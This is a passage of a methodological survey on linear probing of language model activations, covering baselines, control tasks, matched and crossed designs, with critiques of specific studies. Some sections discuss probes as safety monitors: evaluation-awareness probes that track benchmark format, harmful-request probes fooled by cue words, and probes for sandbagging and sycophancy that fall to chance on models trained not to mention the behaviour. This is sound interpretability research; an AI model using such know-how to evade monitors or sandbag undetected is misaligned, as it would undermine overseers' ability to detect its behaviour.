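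For the shuffled-label baseline, the researcher assigns the training labels to items at random and trains the probe again. This shows how far a score can differ from chance by luck, which matters most when there are few items. But a probe that picks up any real difference between the two groups of inputs will beat this baseline, even if that difference is unrelated to the property being probed.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, show how large those differences can be. They asked whether a model's activations reveal that it has memorised a text. They collected passages that a model had memorised, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each that it had not memorised. They trained a probe to separate originals from paraphrases, and tested it on a passage left out of its training.

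With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50%. Rupa and Andy then wrote a second set of paraphrases and trained probes to separate it from the first, though the model had memorised neither. Accuracy reached about 70% in the middle of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B. Anyone who used only shuffled labels as a baseline would have mistaken this above-chance accuracy for evidence of memorisation. Rupa and Andy therefore subtract it from the probe's accuracy on originals against paraphrases and report the difference.

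### Input embeddings

A probe on layer 0 uses only the word itself, because the network has not yet added any context. If a probe on a later layer is more accurate than this baseline, the word alone can't explain the gain. The baseline is high in BERT, where Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

Pimentel and colleagues build a similar baseline into their measure. They replace each activation vector with a fixed vector for the word, and count only the information that the original vector adds:

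gain = H(z | word vector) − H(z | activations)

Labelling the grammatical links between words depends more on context than labelling parts of speech does. On this task, BERT improved on fastText vectors in all eleven languages, but the gain was never more than about 12% of the total uncertainty about the label.

If a probe on a later layer beats one on layer 0, that shows only that context helped, and context includes the identity of the neighbouring words. The evidence is even weaker when the probe reads the last token and every prompt ends with the same word, because any later layer can then beat layer 0 easily. A classifier trained on word counts from the whole prompt is a stricter baseline.

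### Arbitrary labels by word type

A probe with many weights may learn the task by itself, by memorising which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with language, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. They then define

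selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers above its word vectors. On layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but memorisation could account for much more of the multilayer probe's score. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

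Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The untrained network in this table has random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Multilayer probe: accuracy | Multilayer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

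Probes on layer 1 have the highest accuracy, and probes on layer 2 have the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate because they can identify the word more easily there, not because layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table that gives unknown words the most common label. Choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at building such a table. They see no reason to penalise probes for memorising words, because doing so is a normal part of knowing a language.

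Hewitt and Liang noticed that their multilayer probe often mistook names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals. They suggested that the probe was combining features in ways that misrepresent the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so a simple probe is more likely to mislead.

This reply works if the aim is to estimate the total information in the activations. It works less well for comparing layers, because memorisation could produce the difference that the researcher wants to explain. This is a reason to report accuracy on arbitrary labels, but not a reason to maximise selectivity.

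A more serious problem is that accuracy on arbitrary labels depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li and colleagues ran the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. The same kind of multilayer probe scored 69.6% on the trained network and 45.7% on the random one. Neither network contains the arbitrary labels, but the probe does better on the trained one because words are easier to tell apart there.

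A layer can therefore become more selective simply because words are harder to identify there. This explains all of layer 2's advantage in selectivity over layer 1 in ELMo. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on arbitrary labels.

Selectivity also depends on the task. Li and Subramani found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages but close to zero for the lemma, and concluded that models memorise lexical relationships. But a word's form nearly always determines its lemma, so predicting lemmas is much like looking up a label for each word. We would expect selectivity near zero on such a task whatever the model does.

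### An untrained network

Even layers with random weights mix information from different words, and a probe may be able to use that mixture. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy can rule out the possibility that the architecture alone produced the score.

An untrained baseline's accuracy depends heavily on which weights are reset. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but used random layers above them, and their probe still reached 96.3% on parts of speech, close to its score on the trained network. Li and colleagues reset everything in GPT-2, including the word vectors, and their multilayer probe fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. Keeping the word vectors is a better way to test what the layers contribute, because resetting everything tests the whole of pretraining.

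Rupa and Andy applied this control to their study of memorisation. In Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model, the gap averaged 0.323 across layers, which was eight standard deviations above the shuffled-label baseline. It averaged 0.188 in a randomly initialised copy, which had memorised nothing, so the copy's gap must come from other differences between the originals and their paraphrases.

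However, the gap changed with depth very differently in the two networks. In the untrained network, it was largest at layer 1 (0.327) and fell to −0.042 at layer 6. In the trained network, it reached 0.643 at layer 4 and was still 0.241 at layer 6. Rupa and Andy conclude that the architecture accounts for about three fifths of the average effect, and they base their claims on the deeper layers.

The second step, comparing the networks layer by layer, is sounder than the first. The three-fifths figure assumes that the effects of architecture and training add up, but training may have replaced whatever the random layers were doing. The layer-by-layer comparison doesn't need this assumption, and the untrained network has no positive gap at layer 6. The comparison uses only seven passages, so the exact figures could easily change.

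### Neighbouring words

A probe can be more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the trained network doesn't represent the property, because the trained network's vectors may contain more information about the surrounding words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) tested how much of this information BERT's vectors contain by training a probe to identify the words near a given word from that word's vector, using a vocabulary of 8,282 words.

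At layer 3, the probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time. At layer 2, it predicted the previous word correctly 51.2% of the time. From layer 0, its accuracy was at most 12%. Accuracy fell with distance, reaching at most 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider these figures conservative, because a probe that misses the exact word may still recover a similar one, which would often be just as useful.

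These results suggest that a probe with access to only one word's vector can still use information about the rest of the sentence, contrary to what researchers often assume. A probe that can tell that a word stands between "the" and "of" can guess that it is a noun, even if BERT has no representation of nouns. Under what Kunz and Kuhlmann call the context-only hypothesis, the probe learns its task only from the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis.

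None of the baselines above can do so. Arbitrary labels test only memorisation, and layer 0 contains no context. An untrained network mixes in context, but perhaps less usefully than a trained one. Trained networks also differ in how usefully they do this. The next word could be recovered from ELMo's best layer only 43.7% of the time, so BERT's better results on grammar could partly reflect its keeping more information about neighbouring words.

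The hypothesis fits the profile for parts of speech well. In English BERT, Kunz and Kuhlmann later found that the first three layers contributed 83% of the total gain for words with their usual part of speech and 75% for the others. A word's immediate neighbours also become easiest to read in those layers. The hypothesis is less convincing for coreference, where the two phrases may be many words apart.

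### What a profile supports after the baselines

Suppose a probe for some property scores well at layer 16. It beats the majority class, shuffled labels, layer 0 and an untrained copy of the network, and it does much better on real labels than on arbitrary ones. This is good evidence that training made the property, or something correlated with it in the dataset, easier to read at layer 16 than in the words. We can't tell from these results which of the two the probe is reading, because a probe that relies on neighbouring words or other surface features can also beat all these baselines.

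Such a profile also supports "by layer 16" better than "at layer 16", since an earlier layer may have done the work.

The order of two tasks is weaker evidence still. In a pipeline, later steps use the results of earlier ones. But the order in BERT could also arise if the network worked out each property from the words, independently of the others, and properties that depend on more context took more layers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to remove information from a layer and see what changes, as later studies of BERT did.

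An accuracy profile can be more useful as evidence against a mechanism than for one. Suppose later layers read a property from layer 8 as a weighted sum of its activations. A linear probe with enough training data should then predict that property from layer 8 better than chance. If it doesn't, the proposed mechanism is probably wrong.

The baselines do nothing for the generalisation claim, because none of them makes the test inputs any less like the pretraining data.

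## Comparisons that hold surface features fixed

If the harmful requests in a dataset are blunt commands and the harmless ones are polite questions, a probe can separate them by tone and still beat all the usual baselines. Researchers therefore use matched comparisons, in which the inputs differ in the property under study but are alike in stated surface features, such as length, vocabulary, layout and source.

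Studies from 2025 and 2026 have applied this idea to reasoning types, test-like prompts and harmful requests, among other things. Most found that the probes depended heavily on surface features. However, some of the controls are flawed, and in a few cases the probes clearly outperformed the surface features they were compared with.

### Three reasoning types from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, represents three types of reasoning differently: deduction (working out what must follow), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). For each type, they took 250 problems from a single benchmark, using LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction. At every layer, they trained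 a linear probe to identify the type from the activations at the prompt's last token. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

In this dataset, the examples labelled "deduction" are exactly the ones from LogiQA, so the curve would look the same if the probe were only recognising the benchmark.

Sahoo and colleagues tried to separate the two by regressing out the surface features. They used a linear regression to predict the activations at layer 32 from each problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the original separation was "entirely format-driven".

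This doesn't follow, because the result was practically certain in advance. Predicting activations from the source amounts to computing each benchmark's average activation vector. Subtracting those averages leaves all three benchmarks, and all three reasoning types, with an average of zero. When groups of equal size have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every activation a weight of zero, as in the exclusive-or example, and assigns each type a probability of one third. Regressing out option count and length as well doesn't change this argument, and the penalty term in their regression changes it very little.

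Suppose Qwen3-14B had one activation that was always 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction, whatever the format of the problem. Subtracting each benchmark's average would turn all of these values into zero, and the probe would fall to chance. A fall to chance is therefore about equally likely whether or not the model represents reasoning types, so it is almost no evidence either way.

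Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only option count and length in future. That would partly help, but only the abduction problems have two options, so removing option count would also remove the average difference between abduction and the other two types.

Their figure for option count also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options names the type correctly 33.3% of the time. But all 250 abduction problems have two options and the other 500 problems have four. A classifier that answers "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four gets 250 + 250 of the 750 problems right, which is 66.7%. A score of 33.3% suggests that the classifier didn't use the option count. The error doesn't affect the residual result, because the source already determines the option count, but the reported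 figure understates how well option count alone predicts the type.

A third check, limited to the 500 problems with four options, is more informative. The probe still distinguished deduction from induction almost perfectly, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. Topic, vocabulary and the passages that come with LogiQA problems could still explain the result, as could the type of reasoning.

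Sahoo and colleagues are right that 100% accuracy in this design is no evidence that the model represents reasoning types separately, but they go too far when they say it has no separate representations of them. Settling the question requires benchmarks that each contain several reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues propose looking at subtypes of problems within LogiQA.

They cite two further tests to support their conclusion, and both are weak. In one, they compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. They call this near random, but with several hundred texts it is well above the 33.3% expected by chance.

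The other test was an intervention that added the average difference between two reasoning types to the model's activations at layer 32. On 15 problems it had previously got wrong, the model now got 6 right, compared with an average of 4.75 with random vectors of the same size. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the real one, which gives p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286. With only 15 problems, this test could easily have missed a real effect. Corrected answers are also only indirect evidence that the reasoning type changed.

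Shared templates can cause a similar problem when researchers compare tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from text in which a model reasons step by step. They inserted each activation into a prompt that asks only for the answer, and recorded whether the model then answered correctly. They trained probes to predict this outcome from the activations, and tested the probes on other tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 when the training and test tasks had the same reasoning type, and 0.65 when the types differed.

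That gap might mean that tasks of one type share something inside the model, but part of it could also come from tasks that are versions of the same template with three, five or seven objects. Counting each direction separately, such versions make up 12 of the 92 same-type pairings. Even perfect transfer between them could not produce the whole gap. If they averaged 0.90, they would account for half of it, because the other same-type pairings would then average 0.68. Recalculating the gap without those 12 pairings would be an easy check.

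### Predicting activations from features

Researchers who can't rebuild a dataset can still try to separate correlated features statistically. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, do this by reversing the usual direction of probing. Their "encoding probe" is a regression that predicts a layer's activations from a list of features. Its score is the unexplained variance (UV), the share of the variation in the activations that the features fail to predict. They then remove one set of features, F, fit the regression again and see how much worse it does:

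contribution of F = UV(all features except F) − UV(all features)

Removing grammatical features from a regression while keeping word identity can show whether a layer holds grammatical information beyond word identity. Shen and colleagues described each word in BERT's input with a fastText vector and a set of syntactic features, such as its part of speech and its depth in the sentence's parse tree. Unexplained variance (UV) rose when they removed the syntactic features, even though the word vectors remained. They conclude that word identity does not fully account for the grammatical information in BERT.

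The conclusion may be right, but the syntactic set also contained the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT adds a code for each position to its input, so removing position could raise UV even in a network that encoded no grammar. The features also left out the neighbouring words, which Kunz and Kuhlmann had shown BERT's vectors hold much information about.

The encoding probe is more convincing as a check on what a high decoding score means. Shen and colleagues applied it to wav2vec2, a speech model, after training it further to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers better than the baseline. Yet removing the features for speech sounds hardly raised UV in those layers, while removing the speaker's identity left almost all the variation unexplained. A property can therefore be decodable from a layer but account for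 very little of its variation. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational, so it can't show what the model uses.

The method could not have separated source from type in the study of reasoning types, because the two always occur together in its data. Either can replace the other in the regression, so removing just one would change nothing, and both contributions would be zero. That result would at least have revealed the problem, whereas regressing out the source attributes everything the two share to the source. Separating them requires new data in which they do not always occur together.

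### Crossing the concept with the format

In a crossed design, researchers collect every combination of the concept and the surface feature. Suppose that a layer holds one number c for the concept and another number f for the format, each either +1 or −1. A linear probe computes

score = αc + βf

If a probe's score is αc + βf, where c is the concept and f is the format, each coded as +1 or −1, then the score is (α + β)c whenever c and f are equal. If they are always equal in the training data, the data determine only the sum of the weights, and a probe that uses only format fits as well as one that uses only the concept. An input with c = −1 and f = +1 gets the score β − α, which is positive if format has the larger weight and negative if the concept does.

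A probe tends to give more weight to the feature that changes the activations more. In tests of 37 text features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the probe usually followed the feature that shifted the average activations more when two features coincided in the training texts. Lying, harmfulness and flattery of the user were among the weakest features by this measure, so a probe trained to detect one of them may instead detect a stronger feature that coincides with it.

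Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Other researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests and treated the probes' accuracy as evidence of this ability, although the two also differ in format. Many benchmark questions, for instance, have lettered answer options.

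Devbunova used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and assembled four groups of prompts:

- evaluation prompts in benchmark format, from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K;
- evaluation prompts in casual format, each the first turn of a dialogue from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations;
- deployment prompts in casual format, each the first message of a conversation from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with AI assistants;
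- deployment prompts in benchmark format, for which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions.

She trained one probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user messages, and another on all four groups. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
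|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications followed the format in every group. Rewriting user messages as benchmark questions raised the share it classified as evaluations from zero to 94.5%, and the figure was nearly the same at every reported layer from 8 to 31. The probe was probably not just detecting DeepSeek's writing, because it classified almost none of the messages as evaluations when DeepSeek rewrote them in an academic tone but left them in free form. These results are strong evidence that the usual probe detects benchmark format.

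DeepSeek had filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions, and before Devbunova removed them, the usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the questions as evaluations. The answers had hidden part of the format effect, so imperfect matching can also make a surface feature look less important than it is.

The second probe's scores are harder to interpret. Devbunova takes them to mean that a probe can learn the underlying concept once format no longer reveals the answer, but the probe can also succeed by recognising the kind of content each dataset contains, because both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and all the evaluation prompts come from datasets built for testing. The probe was trained on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested on the other 20%, so its training data included examples from every dataset.

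Evaluation and deployment prompts still differ in other ways within each format. The benchmark-style evaluation questions are originals, while the deployment questions are DeepSeek's rewrites. The casual evaluation prompts are lines of dialogue from MuTual, while the casual deployment prompts are requests to an assistant. Devbunova matched the lengths of only the benchmark questions and the casual user messages, and the MuTual lines are shorter than either.

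The probe's perfect score on MuTual is a reason for doubt. A reader who sees only the opening line of a conversation, without a question or answer options, has little reason to suspect a test, so a probe that labels every such line an evaluation has probably learned to recognise MuTual's style.

Both probes also classified none of the 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations. These prompts exist to test models, so a probe that detects evaluations in general might have caught some of them. However, they read like real requests, and Llama may be unable to identify them as tests.

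The crossed design showed what the usual probe detects, but it crossed concept with format and not with source. A better test of the second probe would be to train it on some evaluation datasets and test it on others, with new deployment prompts from outside ShareGPT.

### Harmful requests and cue words

Several groups have proposed using probes to detect harmful requests, because such probes often score nearly 100%. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to separate a dataset of harmful prompts from a dataset of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

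They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which classify a prompt using only how often its words and short word sequences appear in each class. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Word statistics are therefore almost enough to tell the datasets apart, so a probe's high score on these datasets is weak evidence that it detects harmfulness. The result doesn't show that the probe uses the same word statistics, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

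Wang and colleagues tested what the probes relied on by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. They also classified as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

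When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend on the phrasing of instructions in harmful prompts. The first swap supports this well, but the paraphrases are weaker evidence, because a probe might classify any unfamiliar prompt as harmless. Their tests on new datasets suggest that the probes do this. Probes trained on other harmful prompts classified at most 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmful, but correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset. Paraphrasing harmful prompts as well would have distinguished between the two explanations.

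The layer made little difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 97.9% at the first layer and 99.5% at the last. If a probe can predict a label this well after one layer, the label is probably closely tied to surface features of the text.

These results don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues make the same point, because the models classified harmful prompts well when asked directly. Phrasing was enough to solve the probes' training task, so the probes could succeed without using such a representation.

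*The Illusion of Intent* reports a larger effect of removing cue words. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of its probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes relied on those words. The paper calls this a collapse, but a probe that has lost its signal should score about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe ranks the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90, so the activations still separate the two groups very well.

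Removing words can create such a reversal. Suppose a probe counts alarming words, and each malicious prompt contains three while each harmless one contains one. The AUROC is 1.0. If a researcher deletes the alarming words only from the malicious prompts, the harmless ones now score higher and the AUROC is 0. If the researcher deletes them from both groups, every prompt gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. An AUROC near 0 is therefore a reason to check whether the deletion introduced a difference between the groups.

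*The Illusion of Intent* also pairs malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, so nothing has to be deleted. Standard probes had trouble with these pairs. In a small pilot, probes trained on such pairs did substantially better, so the trouble came at least partly from what the standard probes had learned.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* gives an example of a signal that does disappear. It studied probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can), sycophancy and bias. The text often gives such behaviour away, for example when the system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it in its reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text from the ordinary setup. For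 bias it was 0.58, compared with 0.74. Some of that drop could come from the change of model, but 0.51 is about what a probe would score by chance.

### When a probe beats the text

Some probes do much better than classifiers that see only the text. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether a model's activations before it starts to answer show what a request requires. They gave each request three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

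On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on 1,600 requests scored 94.0% on 920 others, while the best of three text classifiers scored 86.0%. The probes' lead was larger on 220 further requests with misleading wording. For example, one question mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but the question already gives the number of cables in stock.

| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
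|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Single words and word pairs | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words, word pairs and letter sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence vectors from E5, a text-encoding model | 84.13% | 37.27% |

This is good evidence that the probes use more than the cues that mislead the text classifiers. The probes clearly use some of those cues too, since their accuracy fell by 34 points.

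The probe's accuracy differed across the three labels. On requests designed to mislead about changes to the world, it got that label right 97% of the time, but this may show only that the model recognises verbs well. Choo and colleagues assign the label by the explicit verb, so "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user means to book one. The other two labels are a better test of whether the model understands the request, and accuracy on them was much lower, at 73% for outside information and 67% for processing. Choo and colleagues accept that stylistic shortcuts may remain, and that their experiments do not show whether models use this information to choose tools.

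*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) reports a similar lead for probes on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The study used 1,128 questions, 188 from each level, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Probes on four models reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for a classifier that weights each word by its rarity and 62% for one that uses sentence vectors.

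They conclude that surface wording does not fully explain the probes' accuracy. This holds for the wording these two classifiers can use, but the word classifier learns about English only from its training questions. If "enumerate" never appears in them, the classifier has no way to relate it to "list". A language model has learned that the words are similar from its pretraining data, so a probe on its activations can treat them alike. The 17-point lead could therefore come from what the model has learned about words and phrases, without any representation of how demanding a question is. Llama and Qwen reached 90% by layers 4 and 2 respectively, which is early enough to make this plausible.

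The probes often confused questions about applying knowledge with questions about creating something, although these levels are far apart in the taxonomy. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that both kinds of question are often phrased as commands. The questions came from two datasets, one of students' queries and one of multiple-choice questions. If the datasets contain the levels in different proportions, a probe could partly predict a question's level from its source, even with 188 questions at each level.

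Raimondi and Gabbrielli also added the direction for "creating" to one model's activations and found that the level predicted by a probe rose by about 1 to 1.5. This rise is expected, because adding the direction moves the activations towards the region that the probe classifies as "creating". They recognise that it does not show a change in the model's reasoning. They quote some outputs that seem more analytical, but stronger changes made the text repetitive and incoherent.

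A text classifier's score is only a lower bound on what surface features can achieve. A better classifier, more training data or an omitted feature might raise the score. Sentence vectors did worse than word weights on Bloom's taxonomy, and the classifier with the most features did worst on the misleading requests, so a baseline that seems more sophisticated may be easier to beat than a simpler one.

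Researchers also can't solve this by making the baseline more powerful. The text determines the label, so a powerful enough text classifier would use the request's meaning and match the probe. E5 is itself a transformer, so if it had matched Llama, the reason might have been only that both networks represent the property. To rule out a surface explanation, researchers need to know the best performance that surface features alone could achieve.

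### A computed ceiling for the rival

For some tasks, researchers can calculate that maximum. A login page, for example, might lock an account after three failed attempts and reset the count when the user logs out. A transcript of events determines whether the user is logged in, logged out or locked out, but never states it. Researchers ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small language model, on about 4,000 invented transcripts of this kind, and used a linear probe on its activations to identify the current state out of six possibilities. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier given only the text.

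The rival explanation is that the activations record which events have happened but not their order. Often that would be enough. In other cases the same events lead to different states in different orders, as with one login and one logout. A method that ignores order must give the same answer for every transcript with the same collection of events, so the best it can do is to name the most common state for that collection. If 6 of 10 such transcripts end logged in and 4 end logged out, no order-blind method gets more than 6 right. Over the whole set, with B for a collection of events and s for a state, the ceiling is

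maximum accuracy = Σ P(B) × (largest P(s | B) over all states s)

On the transcripts where order matters, the probe scored 80.8%, while the ceiling for methods that ignore order was 60.4%. A classifier trained on word counts scored only 53%. Using that classifier as the baseline would have put the probe's lead at 28 points instead of 20, and left open whether a better order-blind classifier could close the gap. The ceiling rules that out because it applies to every order-blind method, including ones that nobody has built. For the likelihood ratio, this means that the probability of a score like 80.8% under the order-blind explanation is known to be close to zero and doesn't have to be guessed.

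Beating the ceiling does not rule out methods that use some of the order of events. A probe could do fairly well by finding the most recent login or logout, without any record of the state. The probe's mistakes suggest that the model does not track everything. When order mattered and the choice was between two failed attempts and a locked account, which differ only in the number of failures, the probe was right 50.8% of the time. Researchers could compute another ceiling for methods that use only the last few events and check whether the probe beats that too.

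These results come from layer 18. The probe was more accurate at layer 4, but a control with arbitrary labels suggested that early layers helped the probe memorise the transcripts' templates.

### Steps of a sound matched comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests by more than their wording. Given the problems above, the researcher could use the following procedure.

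1. List the rival explanations before training any probe. Here they might be source, length, topic, alarming words and the phrasing of the instruction.
2. Build the dataset so that each surface feature is equally common in both classes. Every source should supply harmful and harmless requests, and each request should have a partner that shares its vocabulary and layout. If a language model rewrites one member of a pair, it should rewrite the other too.
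3. Train text classifiers on the listed features. They should score near chance, and if they don't, the matching has failed. Where possible, calculate the ceiling for each rival as well.
4. Keep both members of a pair on the same side of the split between training and test items, and hold out whole sources and templates. Otherwise the probe can succeed by recognising material that it has seen.
5. Check that the control could have left a real signal in place. For example, add an artificial signal for the concept to the activations and make sure that the probe can still find it after the control. Regressing out the source would have failed this check in the study of reasoning types.
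6. Report the score for each combination of concept and surface feature separately. An average can hide a probe that is right whenever the two agree and wrong whenever they don't. An AUROC well below 0.5 needs an explanation too.

If the probe still scores well, the researcher can say that, on inputs of this kind, this type of probe can read a difference between the layer's activations for harmful and harmless requests that the matched features don't explain. This is a stronger form of the claim that the property is decodable, but it doesn't by itself show that the model uses the difference or how the model computes it.

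The result also depends on the list of surface features in the first step. Two different requests always differ in some surface feature, so a critic can propose that the probe detects that difference instead. The critic should then have to name a feature that someone can match in the next experiment.

If the probe scores at chance, then a probe of this kind, with this much training data, found no difference beyond the matched features. A different probe might find one, as Lee and Kondor (2026) confirmed with an exclusive-or (XOR) experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*.

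## Comparisons of probe results with what the model says and does

Even a well-matched probing experiment describes only a model's activations. Several studies have compared probe results with the model's answers, which are separate evidence. In one large study, probe scores were largely unrelated to how well models performed. In others, a probe could detect a property that the model's answers did not reflect. Researchers often describe this as the model knowing more than it says.

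### What a minimal pair establishes

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". Researchers count a language model as correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. A correct result shows that the model's output is sensitive to the difference, but not that the model has learned an abstract rule.

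A table of how often one English word follows another would also have a higher count for "keys are" than for "keys is", even though it doesn't represent subjects or plurals.

Researchers use harder sentence pairs to rule out cues from neighbouring words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun next to the verb is singular, so a model that relied on that noun would choose "is". *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews many such tests. An early recurrent network made more mistakes as the number of misleading nouns rose, but BERT was almost perfect. In another study, researchers made nonsense sentences by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, and recurrent networks lost little accuracy. This is better evidence of abstraction because the networks could not rely on familiar word combinations.

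Each change rules out only the cues it targets. A rule that makes the verb agree with the first noun also gets the cabinet sentence right. Millière describes a study by Lee and Schuster (2022) in which GPT-2 seems to have relied on a similar rule. GPT-2 almost always chose the correct pronoun in sentences like "The artist persuaded the lawyers to introduce themselves", where the pronoun refers to the nearest noun. It did no better than chance in sentences like "The artist promised the lawyers to introduce herself", where the pronoun refers to the more distant noun, and it tended to choose a pronoun that agreed with the nearest noun.

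Results also depend on how researchers obtain the answer. When Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical, its accuracy was low. Hu and colleagues turned the same sentences into minimal pairs and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the two sentences in each pair. By this measure, the models were nearly perfect on most constructions. As Millière notes, a direct question also requires the model to interpret the word "grammatical" and put a judgement into words. A gap between a probe's result and a model's stated answer may therefore come from how the question was asked.

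### Parse trees and grammatical accuracy in 32 models

BLiMP is a widely used collection of English minimal pairs, with 67 types of pair and 1,000 template-generated examples of each. In the benchmark's original tests, GPT-2 got 81.5% right, compared with an estimated 88.6% for an individual person.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models do better on the grammar benchmark BLiMP when grammar is easier to read from their activations. For each of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they trained three probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, which links related words, such as a verb and its subject or an adjective and its noun.

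The structural probe treats the tree as a set of distances. Let h_i be the activation vector for word i, and d_ij the number of links between words i and j in the tree. The probe learns a matrix B that makes

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d_ij

Agarwal and colleagues connected each sentence's words using the links with the smallest total predicted distance. The probe's score is the share of true links recovered this way. The orthogonal probe is a variant of the structural one, and the head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. The researchers trained the probes on a standard collection of parsed sentences, used the same collection to choose the best layer, and applied them to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair.

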